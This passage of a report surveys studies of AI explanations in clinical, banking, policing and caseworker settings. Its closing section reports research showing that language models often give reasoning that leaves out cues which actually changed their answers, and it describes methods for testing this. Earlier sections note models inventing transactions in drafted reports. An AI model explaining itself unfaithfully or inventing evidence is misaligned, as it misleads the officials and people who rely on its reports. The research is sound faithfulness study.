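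| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary practice. The AI's error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers didn't compare the results with readings done without AI, so we don't know how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged anyway. Still, even the most experienced group judged fewer than half of the 12 correctly.

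Radiologists might have noticed more of the mistakes if they had seen the reasons behind each suggestion. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with other clinicians: hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. They read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians were randomly assigned to receive AI predictions with explanations and 231 to receive predictions alone.

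In Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. When the predictions were systematically biased, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations didn't reduce the harm. The 4.4-point gain isn't evidence that explanations help either, because it combines their effect with that of the predictions.

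Few researchers have run tests like this. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging software, most often heat maps showing which parts of an image mattered to the prediction. Only six of the studies explicitly measured safety, meaning whether explanations make clinicians less likely to accept a wrong prediction.

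| What researchers measured | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In one of the two negative safety studies, clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, even on cases it had misclassified. In the second, giving clinicians more detailed explanations made diagnoses less accurate. In the study with mixed results, explanations raised confidence in both right and wrong predictions. Both positive studies used designs meant to counter over-reliance, one by presenting contrasting explanations.

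Six studies are too few to settle the matter, and the larger numbers in the other rows are less encouraging than they look. "Usefulness" mostly means that clinicians rated the explanations as useful, which doesn't show that acting on them worked. In one of the better studies, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map wasn't statistically significant. In another, 45 emergency physicians used a system with heat maps on real patients and didn't change their diagnoses. About 60% of the 51 studies had a high risk of bias, largely because they involved so few clinicians.

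Heat maps also have little bearing on whether a product qualifies for the FDA's exemption, which excludes software that analyses images, however well the developer explains it. Insulin dosing is closer to the kind of decision the exemption covers.

### When the explanation is wrong

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of an AI system that recommends insulin doses. Four junior doctors and four who were more senior chose doses for 40 cases, and the researchers compared these doses with those chosen by three specialists.

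| What the doctors saw | Average error | Confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's records only | 1.14 units | 7.18 |
| Records and AI dose | 1.01 units | 7.79 |
| Records, AI dose and explanation | 0.89 units | 8.49 |

The explanation had no statistically significant effect on accuracy beyond that of the AI dose alone, but the doctors' confidence rose by another 0.7 points.

The researchers then used ten cases to test faulty explanations. Without telling the doctors, they kept the AI's doses but shuffled the explanations so that each dose was attributed to the wrong factors. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations happened to make medical sense. The benefit of the AI's help shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for the junior doctors.

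The experiment had only eight doctors and ten cases, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect. The benefit score also combined accuracy with confidence, and part of the drop may mean only that doctors felt less sure, which would be a sensible reaction to an explanation that makes no medical sense. The experiment didn't include a convincing explanation for a bad dose, which is a more dangerous combination.

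He and colleagues produced their good explanations in a way that makes that combination more likely. They began with a relative of SHAP that also gives credit to pairs of factors. Specialists reviewed the results, and engineers added constraints to make the explanations agree with medical knowledge. In one case, doctors had cut a patient's lunchtime insulin from 6 units to 3, and the patient's after-lunch blood sugar had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. This suggests the patient needs more insulin, but the original explanation counted it as a reason to give less. After the engineers added a constraint, the explanation counted it as a reason to give more.

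Changes like this raised the share of items that specialists judged fully correct from 52.5% to 74.3%. But the constraints applied only to the explanation, not to the model that chose the dose. If the model did lower the dose in response to this pattern, the corrected explanation hid a dangerous fault that the original had revealed. The specialists were judging how plausible the explanations were, and a doctor who relied on the improved version could make less safe decisions with more confidence.

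### What happens to a doctor who disagrees?

Even a doctor who notices a mistake may hesitate to overrule the software for fear of a lawsuit. Price, Gerke and Cohen suggested in 2019 that American malpractice law might instead discourage doctors from following AI advice that departs from standard care, because the law favours standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this in 2021 on American adults eligible for jury service. People judged a doctor more reasonable for accepting AI advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended non-standard care, whether the doctor accepted or rejected the advice made no meaningful difference to their judgment.

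In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Their analysis included 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, who took part in 2023 and 2024. Everyone read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The researchers randomly varied whether the AI had recommended a standard or a non-standard dose, and whether the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

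| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | American adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

A doctor who rejects an AI's advice to give the standard dose also departs from standard care, so a low rating could reflect either the rejection or the departure. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's advice. American adults gave ratings 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose given, whether or not it was standard. German physicians rated the non-standard dose 0.76 points higher when the AI had recommended it, but their 0.24-point difference for the standard dose could be due to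 chance. Among German adults, the AI's recommendation made a clear difference only for the standard dose.

The differences are modest. Every average is above the midpoint of the scale, so participants found even the lowest-rated doctor fairly reasonable. They gave ratings rather than verdicts, and they heard no lawyers or expert witnesses. Tacconelli and colleagues also conclude that accepting and rejecting non-standard advice are equivalent, but their test treated differences of up to half a standard deviation as equivalent. That margin is roughly 0.7 to 0.8 points, about as large as the drop in ratings for rejecting standard advice.

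If the ratings are a guide to real cases, a doctor who doubts an unusual recommendation can give standard care instead at little legal risk. The legal pressure falls on a doctor who thinks the standard treatment, which the AI also recommends, is wrong for an unusual patient. Suppose the standard dose would harm 10 of 100 such patients and a lower dose would harm 8, and that injured patients would win 30% of their cases if the doctor had followed the AI and 45% if the doctor had rejected its advice. The doctor would then lose 3 cases by following the advice and 3.6 by choosing the lower dose, even though the lower dose would harm fewer patients.

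These percentages are invented, and a larger difference in harm would reverse the result. Tacconelli and colleagues held harm constant, so we can't learn from their experiment how often doctors face this conflict.

The experiment also can't show whether an explanation would help, because none of the participants saw one. An explanation could reveal a specific fault in the software's advice and so protect a doctor who disagrees with it. If the software had calculated the dose for a patient of 80 kg and this patient weighed 60 kg, the doctor could record that and defend the lower dose. But an explanation can also help the patient's case against the doctor. If it had warned of a risk that the doctor dismissed, the patient's lawyer would surely read it out in court. And a doctor who followed bad advice would look worse if the explanation contained an obvious mistake. A follow-up experiment could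 give participants no explanation, a sound one or a visibly flawed one, and compare the ratings.

Doctors may soon need an answer to this question. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article by Sokol, which reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Sokol advises doctors to be able to justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation with reasons beyond the fact that the software made it, and to record those reasons.

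### Can proven accuracy replace an explanation?

Some people think medicine asks too much of explanations. London, whom Buijsman opposes, pointed to treatments that work for unknown reasons, and *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* compares AI with laboratory tests. Doctors know in general how a blood test works, but they can't explain an individual result. They rely on it anyway because the test has a good record. (The paper thinks explanations of individual AI predictions can still be useful, since they may expose a pattern that suggests an error.)

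Breast screening is a good case for relying on trial results rather than explanations. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women in which radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76. A hospital could defend using that system by citing the trial, even if nobody could explain why the software flagged a particular image.

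Performance figures may also help doctors as much as explanations do. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes an experiment in which 121 participants used AI to diagnose strep throat. One group saw figures on the AI's performance, another saw how much each feature contributed to the AI's output, and the third saw examples. With the AI, all three groups correctly identified between 60% and 62% of infected patients on average, compared with 10% when they used a conventional prediction rule.

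An accurate program doesn't necessarily improve its users' decisions. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) discusses software that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. It recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and sooner, but gave no reasons. In a randomised trial, dispatchers who received the alerts didn't identify significantly more cardiac arrests than those who didn't. Hildt thinks the lack of explanation may have made them hesitate. The number of false alarms may also have discouraged them, but nobody has studied why they ignored the alerts. They would hardly have had time to read an explanation during the call.

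Sánchez describes a similar result from a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Evidence can therefore replace an explanation only if it comes from doctors using the tool, as it did in the Swedish trial.

Evidence of a tool's accuracy also has to exist before hospitals rely on it. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors, who saw one alert at a time, couldn't have worked out these error rates even with a perfectly faithful explanation of each alert. Sepsis alarms don't qualify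 for the exemption from medical device regulation, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by FDA staff (Faruq and Deoras, 2026).

Doctors don't need a faithful explanation of each output if trials show that they do better with the tool on patients like theirs. An unfaithful explanation presented as the model's reasoning is unsafe, because doctors may change a dose based on it. A developer who can't provide a faithful explanation would do better to provide the trial results and a warning about missing data.

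But trial results don't help a doctor contest a particular recommendation. Suppose the insulin software suggests raising a patient's evening dose from 6 units to 8, mainly because of a glucose reading of 14.8 after lunch. A nurse remembers that the patient had just eaten a visitor's cake. The software has no information about the cake, just as the fraud model had none about the sister. If the explanation includes the reading, the nurse has a reason to speak up before anyone gives the injection.

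For a doctor, an explanation is **actionable** if it suggests a check that can change the treatment in time. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, starts with the question of what decision a tool changes, and says that a tool is rarely ready for use if no action is linked to it. Here the doctor can repeat the finger-prick test before dinner and keep the dose at 6 units if the patient's blood sugar has come down.

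## What do investigators and caseworkers need from an AI explanation?

Investigators and caseworkers often start with a flag from software they didn't build, and have to turn it into a document that someone else will rely on. A bank investigator who doubts an alert often can't ask the customer about it, because the question might warn a money launderer that the bank is watching. Caseworkers in benefits offices and child-protection agencies can ask the people involved, and usually should, but they have many files and little time.

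### One alert, from score to report

Suppose a student's bank account in the United States receives $9,600 from 24 people in a week, and almost all of it goes to an account abroad within a day. The student may be a money mule, someone who passes on the proceeds of fraud, knowingly or not. Or the student may have collected $400 from each of 24 classmates for a trip and paid a foreign travel company. The bank's model scores the account 0.93, and the bank sends any account scoring 0.80 or more to an analyst.

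Procedures vary between banks, but an alert like this usually passes through several hands.

| Stage | Who is responsible | What they have to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The team that runs the model | How often its alerts are right, and what it misses |
| Triage | An analyst | Closing the alert, watching the account or passing the case on |
| Investigation | An investigator | The facts and reasoning in the draft report |
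| Filing | A compliance officer, on the bank's behalf | The decision to report, and the report's accuracy and timing |

The final document is a suspicious activity report, which American banks file with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau. According to *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025), the report must identify the subject, give a compliance officer's contact details, and explain who did what, when, where and how. The bank must file within 30 days of detecting the activity, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect, and it mustn't tip off the subject. British law makes the duty more personal, because a firm's nominated officer can commit a crime by failing to report when there are grounds for suspicion.

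The score of 0.93 would be of little use to a detective, who needs the 24 payments, their dates and their destination. The analyst needs a reason to spend an hour on this account instead of the next one. To close the alert, she needs a reason that will still look sound if the student turns out to be a money mule.

A language model can draft the report, but Naik and colleagues got poor results when they gave raw case data directly to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The models handled simple cases well, but in complicated ones they invented interactions and transactions, even when told not to add anything, and checking the drafts used up the time saved. Newer models may invent less. But if a report contains even one invented payment, the investigator accuses a real person on false evidence, and that person won't see the report and can't correct it.

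### Turning a score into a paragraph

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more controlled system at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. A classifier scores each customer using 280 features, such as how many people sent them money in the past 180 days. SHAP then calculates how much each feature contributed to the score. A language model receives the ten features with the largest contributions and writes a short list of red flags for the analyst.

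An earlier version showed analysts SHAP charts, which they found slow to interpret. They preferred sentences, such as one describing a sudden spike in incoming money. Speed matters because the model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week and the bank's three analysts can investigate about 100.

In its first month the system produced 302 alerts, and analysts confirmed 89% of them. The bank's old rules had produced 211 a month, with 61% confirmed. Confirmed cases more than doubled, from about 129 to about 269, but this doesn't show that the paragraphs helped, because the bank had also changed how it selected customers. The analysts read the paragraph before deciding whether the alert was right, so a persuasive paragraph could have raised the confirmation rate by itself. Experiments with fraud analysts can separate these effects. Comparing the confirmed cases with later police orders would be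 a better check.

To choose among three language models, the researchers had evaluators score the paragraphs for 20 alerts on a scale of 1 to 5. They chose GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 4.2 for factual accuracy but only 2.9 for completeness. The most common errors across the three models were exaggerated SHAP values, sometimes by a factor of ten, and misreadings of the ratio between incoming and outgoing money.

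All 20 alerts involved confirmed mules, so the test couldn't show how the paragraphs read when the customer is innocent. The instructions call for red flags but not for innocent explanations. The paragraph about the student would describe many senders and quick transfers abroad. It could be accurate, but it wouldn't prompt the analyst to look for a travel company's invoice.

Zhang and colleagues print two of the paragraphs along with the analysts' verdicts. One cites 97 counterparties and payments to nine countries, which anyone with the account records can check. The other describes a surge in activity and adds that "the entity has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)", which it presents as a possible sign that someone is using established accounts for crime. The 32 years look more like the customer's age, in which case the language model misreported that age as the length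 of the customer's banking history.

The analyst confirmed that alert as a mule account, but that doesn't make every sentence written about it true, and this sentence could have gone into a report. It may also have obscured the role of age, which was the classifier's most influential feature overall, with older customers more likely to be flagged. An analyst told plainly that the customer's age had raised the score could have asked whether age should count.

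### Tying each claim to evidence

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes an anti-money laundering (AML) system meant to prevent such slips by making the language model cite its evidence. The system first collects the relevant transactions, customer details, bank policies and similar past cases, and numbers each item. The language model then recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert, and may cite only those items. It must list contradicting and missing evidence separately from supporting evidence. Another program checks that each citation exists and that dates and amounts match, and sends the draft back if any check fails.

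The researchers call a citation "decorative" if it is real but the recommendation never depended on it. They test for this by removing a key item and running the case again. If the system had cited the student's transfer abroad, they would delete the transfer and check that the new explanation stops citing it and that the recommendation moves in the expected direction. They also look for small, plausible changes to the facts that would reverse the recommendation, and check whether the reasons change to match.

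The table shows the results on synthetic data.

| Measure | Language model alone | With retrieved evidence | With evidence and counterfactual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that exist | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences whose cited evidence contains the names and figures they mention | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Right reaction when a key item is removed | 39% | 57% | 76% |
| Escalated alerts that were truly suspicious | 31% | 49% | 53% |

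Retrieval fixed most of the false citations. The counterfactual checks improved faithfulness more, though the system still failed about a quarter of the removal tests. The last row matters most to the student because almost half the escalated alerts were false alarms, even though nearly all the citations were real. All 24 of her payments are real too, and a paragraph that cited them carefully would look more convincing than a vague one.

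These measures are automatic, and synthetic case files are probably tidier than a bank's. The list of missing evidence may be the best part of the design for the person who signs. An investigator who reads "purpose of the incoming payments: unknown" would know what to find out before accusing anyone.

### A report that rested on no payments

A mistake in another system shows how easily a draft can imply evidence that nobody has. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) describes software for screening instant euro payments, which banks must complete within ten seconds. Abolfadl tested it on about 1.56 million simulated payments. The software also drafts passages for suspicious activity reports from two kinds of counterfactual. One kind names particular payments, such as two whose removal would bring the score below the threshold. The other changes a summary figure about the account and doesn't identify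 any payments.

The software used the same sentence template for both kinds. When it had only a summary figure, it printed "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s):" followed by nothing. The sentence presented the alert as based on payments when there were none to list, although the software hadn't invented any particular transaction.

Abolfadl repaired this by giving each kind of counterfactual its own wording. The second kind now comes with a statement that it concerns an aggregate indicator, identifies no transaction, and doesn't by itself identify conduct to report. This is the right repair because the investigator can see that she still has to find the payments. Most readers would notice the zero in the original wording, but they might have missed the error if the template had printed "several related payments".

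When Abolfadl converted one of the models to a different file format, its scores changed by less than a ten-millionth on average. Because the threshold was extremely low, this changed 774 of 303,129 decisions and raised the number of alerts by 12%. Someone who reruns a score for a court therefore needs the original software as well as the original inputs. KONTOGRAPH saves the explanation shown at the time of each decision in a log where later changes can be detected.

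The second test compared a fast method for explaining alerts with a slower, more thorough one. Their agreement score was 0.90, but the typical alert had only one related payment to choose from, so the two methods could hardly disagree. Abolfadl reports this as a null result. A bank that quoted only the agreement score would have misled its investigators.

### Why some police officers thought no explanation could help

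Police forces use predictive software to decide where to patrol. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of such software with 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 people with no police experience. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes and chose one of four places to patrol. They then saw the choice of a supposed AI assistant and made a final decision. The researchers told participants that an intelligence chief would review their choices.

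Some participants saw no explanation. The others saw a text explanation, a visual one or both. These explanations showed the assistant's confidence and the factors behind its choice, such as past crime and the weather. The assistant was right in four of the eight rounds.

No format made people better at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. On average, the officers were right about four times out of eight and the lay people about three. Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have been right four times. Officers who saw text and visuals together trusted the assistant more than the other officers did (61 versus 41 on a scale from −100 to 100), but they didn't decide better. The difference in trust is weak evidence because there were only about three officers per format. Twelve lay participants said they went along with the AI when an explanation was hard to follow.

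The explanations may have been too complicated, as the text version had room for five percentages. *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement*, by Zocholl, Stampouli and colleagues at Europol's Innovation Lab, recommends plain language and a single numerical measure for police. The assistant was also imaginary, and the researchers decided in advance which places counted as correct, so reading the explanations more carefully might not have revealed the right answer.

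Some officers had a deeper objection. One wrote that "you cannot train a system to do policing", and the study takes its title from another comment. One officer thought AI lacked human intuition and experience, and another thought it rarely captured how an offender thinks.

The objection about bias is the strongest of these. Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offences a year, but police patrol the northern one twice as much and record 40 offences there, compared with 20 in the south. Software trained on those records sends more patrols north, where they record more offences. The explanation "high recorded crime" would be faithful to the model, but the officer couldn't learn from it that the records partly measure where police had been. An officer who already suspects the records therefore has good reason not to be reassured by a clearer chart of them. To check for this bias, the force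 would need other evidence, such as a survey of victims or a period of equal patrols.

### Advice, notices and case notes

Caseworkers sometimes want an answer to a question about the rules more than an explanation of a score. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested chatbot suggestions in a randomised experiment with caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits, who help clients with a dozen or more programmes, including food stamps. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the chatbot raised caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average, with the largest gains in the most difficult cases. Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that newer staff benefited most.

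That is good evidence that the tool helps, but it doesn't show that explanations do, since a caseworker can improve by copying a correct answer. The tool also summarised dense policy manuals in plain language. Use of the chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week pilot. For a caseworker who has to defend the advice later, the most useful addition would be the relevant line of the manual and its date, because benefit rules change.

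Notices to claimants need a different check, one that tests whether the explanation fits the law. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) presents a system that does this and applies it to CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme. A language model translates the regulations into logical rules, each linked to its source, and translates the notice's reasoning in the same way. A program called a solver then checks whether the rules, the facts, the stated reasons and the outcome are logically consistent. If they aren't, it identifies the conflicting rules.

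One notice told a person living alone in San Diego County that the county had ended their benefits because their gross income was too high. They had $728.11 in earnings and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41, and the limit was $2,082. The solver accepted the notice. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the same explanation, the solver correctly rejected the pairing.

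The test used 50 cases from appeal hearings. The system judged both versions correctly in every category except student status, where it was right 90% of the time. It was worse at naming the relevant rule, with scores ranging from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship, where 1 is perfect.

The test is too easy, because no county is likely to write that it has approved someone whose income is too high. Errors in real notices can include counting a relative's money as the claimant's or giving only one of several independent reasons for a refusal. A notice with the wrong income figure would pass if the same figure went into the check. Our household's letter could pass too, since unexplained deposits count as income under the office's rules. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla make clear that they test the justification, not whether the decision was right. The system could still serve as a quick check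 for contradictions before an officer signs, but she would have to verify the facts herself.

Case notes are harder, because staff may disagree about what they show. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, worked with a large Canadian child-welfare agency that worried it was staying involved with some families for too long. They gave a small language model about 6,000 notes from 100 cases. The model gave a yes-or-no answer on whether each note showed work toward an activity in the family's plan, such as attending counselling. One researcher labelled the same notes by hand and consulted colleagues at the agency about the unclear ones.

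Agreement between the model and the researcher was moderate in short cases, at 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.40 in long cases and was 0.47 in the longest. In long cases, the model answered yes for 47% of the notes that the researcher had marked no. A supervisor who relied on those answers could think that work on a family's plan was continuing when it had stalled.

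The model's errors suggest what a useful explanation would contain, although the study didn't test explanations. The model missed relevant notes because it didn't recognise a hospital's acronym or terms such as "Form 1", which a caseworker would know. If the model quoted, next to the activity, the sentence it had relied on, she could catch many misreadings in seconds.

Even a perfect explanation would leave other problems unsolved. In the longest cases, new troubles often made the plan obsolete. A plan might call for a parent to spend time with a child when the parent was now under house arrest. In another case, the plan called for the agency to find a mediator for separated parents, and the caseworker reluctantly mediated between them herself. Frontline staff might count that as progress, while managers might not. The model can show which words it matched, but someone at the agency has to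 decide what counts as progress.

### When staff can't see why a case was flagged

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit claims for manual checks. Non-Dutch citizenship could raise a claimant's score. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials who checked a high-scoring claim received no information about why the model had selected it.

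An official in that position knows that something is supposed to be wrong, but not what. She can only search the whole file for a fault, and among the contracts, invoices and payments she will often find one. Under the authority's rules at the time, a missing document or a small unpaid contribution could mean repaying a whole year's benefit, which for some families came to tens of thousands of euros. Parents who asked what they had done wrong struggled to get an answer, partly because the staff they asked often didn't know. Thousands of families suffered, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

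An explanation wouldn't have prevented all of this, because the model was only one cause. Fraud teams also pursued whole groups of parents because they had used the same childcare agency, and the courts upheld the harsh repayment rule for years. But a plain list of inputs would have shown officials that nationality was among them. An official needs no technical training to recognise that as a bad reason, and she could have reported it. She might also have realised that some flags weren't evidence about the claim in front of her.

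Some caseworkers still receive risk scores without reasons. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field trial in which child-protection workers in the United States met to decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. For families in the group assigned to the tool, a social worker read the children's risk scores aloud, and the note keeper typically wrote them down. A written score helps a later reviewer, but the reviewer would learn much more if the notes also recorded what the team thought the score meant and whether it changed anyone's mind.

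### When an explanation helps people hide

Social media moderators have even less time than caseworkers. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) describes outsourced workers who review hundreds of posts a day, decide each in seconds, and have to memorise complex rules that keep changing. They need one line naming the rule, with the words or image that may break it marked. Users have few ways to challenge the result. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, expect language models to help by summarising long threads for moderators and drafting explanations that users can read when they appeal. A model asked to explain a decision afterwards may give a policy reason that the moderator never considered, so the platform should record the rule she chose at the time. If the platform tells users exactly which phrase triggered a filter, spammers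 can also learn to avoid that phrase.

In every kind of enforcement, an explanation that helps an innocent person respond can also help a guilty one avoid detection. Suppose a bank flags anyone who receives money from ten or more new people in a week. If the bank explains this to a customer it has flagged, an innocent student can account for her payments, but a money mule will stop at nine senders next time. The bank doesn't yet know which of them it is talking to.

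Zocholl and colleagues point out that explanations are most valuable to people the system has wrongly flagged. In their example, police stop someone because a camera system has matched their face to a wanted person's. An innocent person will want to know why, while the real fugitive already knows, and a fugitive whom the system misses won't ask. That is a good reason to give explanations to the people police stop, but it leaves out what fugitives can learn from other people's explanations. If enough of these show that the system relies on the area around the eyes, fugitives may start wearing sunglasses to avoid being matched.

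Governments sometimes treat this risk as a reason to disclose almost nothing. The Dutch state refused to reveal the risk model behind SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, partly because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, largely because outsiders couldn't verify how the system worked. The state's worry was reasonable, but it can't justify keeping everything secret, because some information helps honest people far more than dishonest ones.

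| Information | Use to an honest person | Use to someone avoiding detection |
|---|---|---|
| The payments in question | High, since she can document them | Low, except that it reveals the bank's interest |
| The legal rule the official applied | High | Low, because it is usually public |
| The kinds of data the system uses | Moderate, especially for spotting discrimination | Moderate |
| The exact threshold | Usually low | High |

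The student needs someone to ask what the 24 payments were for, not to tell her that the limit is ten senders. In a benefits case, the office seldom has a reason to hide the deposits, since it wants the claimant to account for them. A fraudster could forge an invoice, but forging one that the care home would confirm is much harder than staying under a known limit. Facts that someone else can confirm are therefore safer grounds to disclose than patterns that a person can easily change.

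Secrecy matters most while an investigation is under way, when even a question about the payments may lead a launderer to move the money. Once the bank has closed the account or prosecutors have brought charges, the suspect knows about the suspicion, so there is less reason to keep the evidence secret. American law still keeps the suspicious activity report confidential, but it allows disclosure of the underlying bank records, and a defendant can respond to those.

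Where secrecy has to continue, a judge or independent reviewer can see the material instead, much as the Court of Justice proposed for trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet*. The reviewer could catch some abuses, such as nationality or postcode raising scores. But the reviewer doesn't know about the classmates and their trip, so this is a poor substitute for asking the student.

### What enforcement and casework each demand

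The difference in who can be asked, and when, changes what a good explanation has to do.

| | Enforcement | Casework |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Every stated payment, date and amount must match a record, and the explanation must distinguish evidence of conduct from a statistical pattern | The explanation must name the inputs that raised the flag, and quote the rule or note the system relied on |
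| Contestability | The file must include innocent explanations and missing evidence from the start, because the suspect may not be able to respond for months | The claimant must see the grounds in time to answer them before losing money or services |
| Actionability | It must suggest an inquiry that won't alert the suspect, or give a reason to close the case | It must suggest a question to ask or a document to request |

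Faithfulness to the model matters less in the final suspicious activity report than in triage. Police can investigate the student's payments without knowing how much each one added to the score, as long as the payments are real. The analyst needs to know what raised the score because she decides whether the case deserves attention. If the main cause was the customer's age, she should look for better evidence before passing the case on.

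A caseworker can usually write to the claimant, list the deposits and ask for an explanation before she decides, and her duty to inquire favors doing so. An investigator who can't write to the student has to look for an innocent explanation herself, for example by checking whether the foreign account belongs to a travel company.

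## Can models be trained to explain their decisions truthfully?

A caseworker who writes to a claimant about her deposits assumes that the deposits led to the flag. This may be wrong if a language model read the file and wrote its own reasons. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) credit Turpin and colleagues with drawing wide attention to the problem in 2023 by showing that models interpret evidence selectively to reach conclusions that seem settled in advance.

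Researchers usually test whether a model's explanations are truthful by planting a cue. They add a line to an exam question, such as a professor's supposed opinion about the answer, and run the model with and without it. If the answer changes, the line made the difference, and a truthful explanation would mention it. Models without special training rarely mention it. In the benefits office, the cue might be a colleague's note on the file that something feels off about this household. If the model flags the claim because of the note but writes only about bank deposits, the officer signs the decision without knowing that it rests on her colleague's hunch.

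Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) automated this kind of test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. Their software inserts reasons that change the prediction and checks whether the explanation reflects them. A second test builds a new input from the stated reasons alone and checks whether the model gives the same answer. If high deposits and two house moves were the reasons for a flag, the model should also flag a file containing little else.

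Planted cues are becoming less useful as a test because they mislead newer models less often. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a measure that doesn't depend on tricking the model.

### Predicting the model's next answer

The measure builds on counterfactual simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output on altered inputs. It works like this:

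1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Researchers choose a similar question that differs in one or two facts.
3. A predictor, usually another language model, sees the first question, the answer and the altered question, and predicts the model's answer to the altered one.
4. The predictor tries again, this time with the explanation.
5. The researchers run the model on the altered question and see which predictions were right.

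Suppose the language model has flagged the household, and the altered claim is the same except that the income report arrived on time. Without an explanation, the predictor has to guess whether the model would flag the altered claim. If the explanation gives the late report as the deciding factor, the predictor should expect no flag.

Mayne and colleagues turn the improvement into a score called Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

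NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor gets 160 of 200 altered claims right without explanations and 170 with them, the NSG is (0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.25, which means the explanations removed a quarter of its 40 errors. An improvement from 50% to 55% is also five points, but it removes only a tenth of the errors, so the NSG is 0.10. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score means the explanations made predictions worse.

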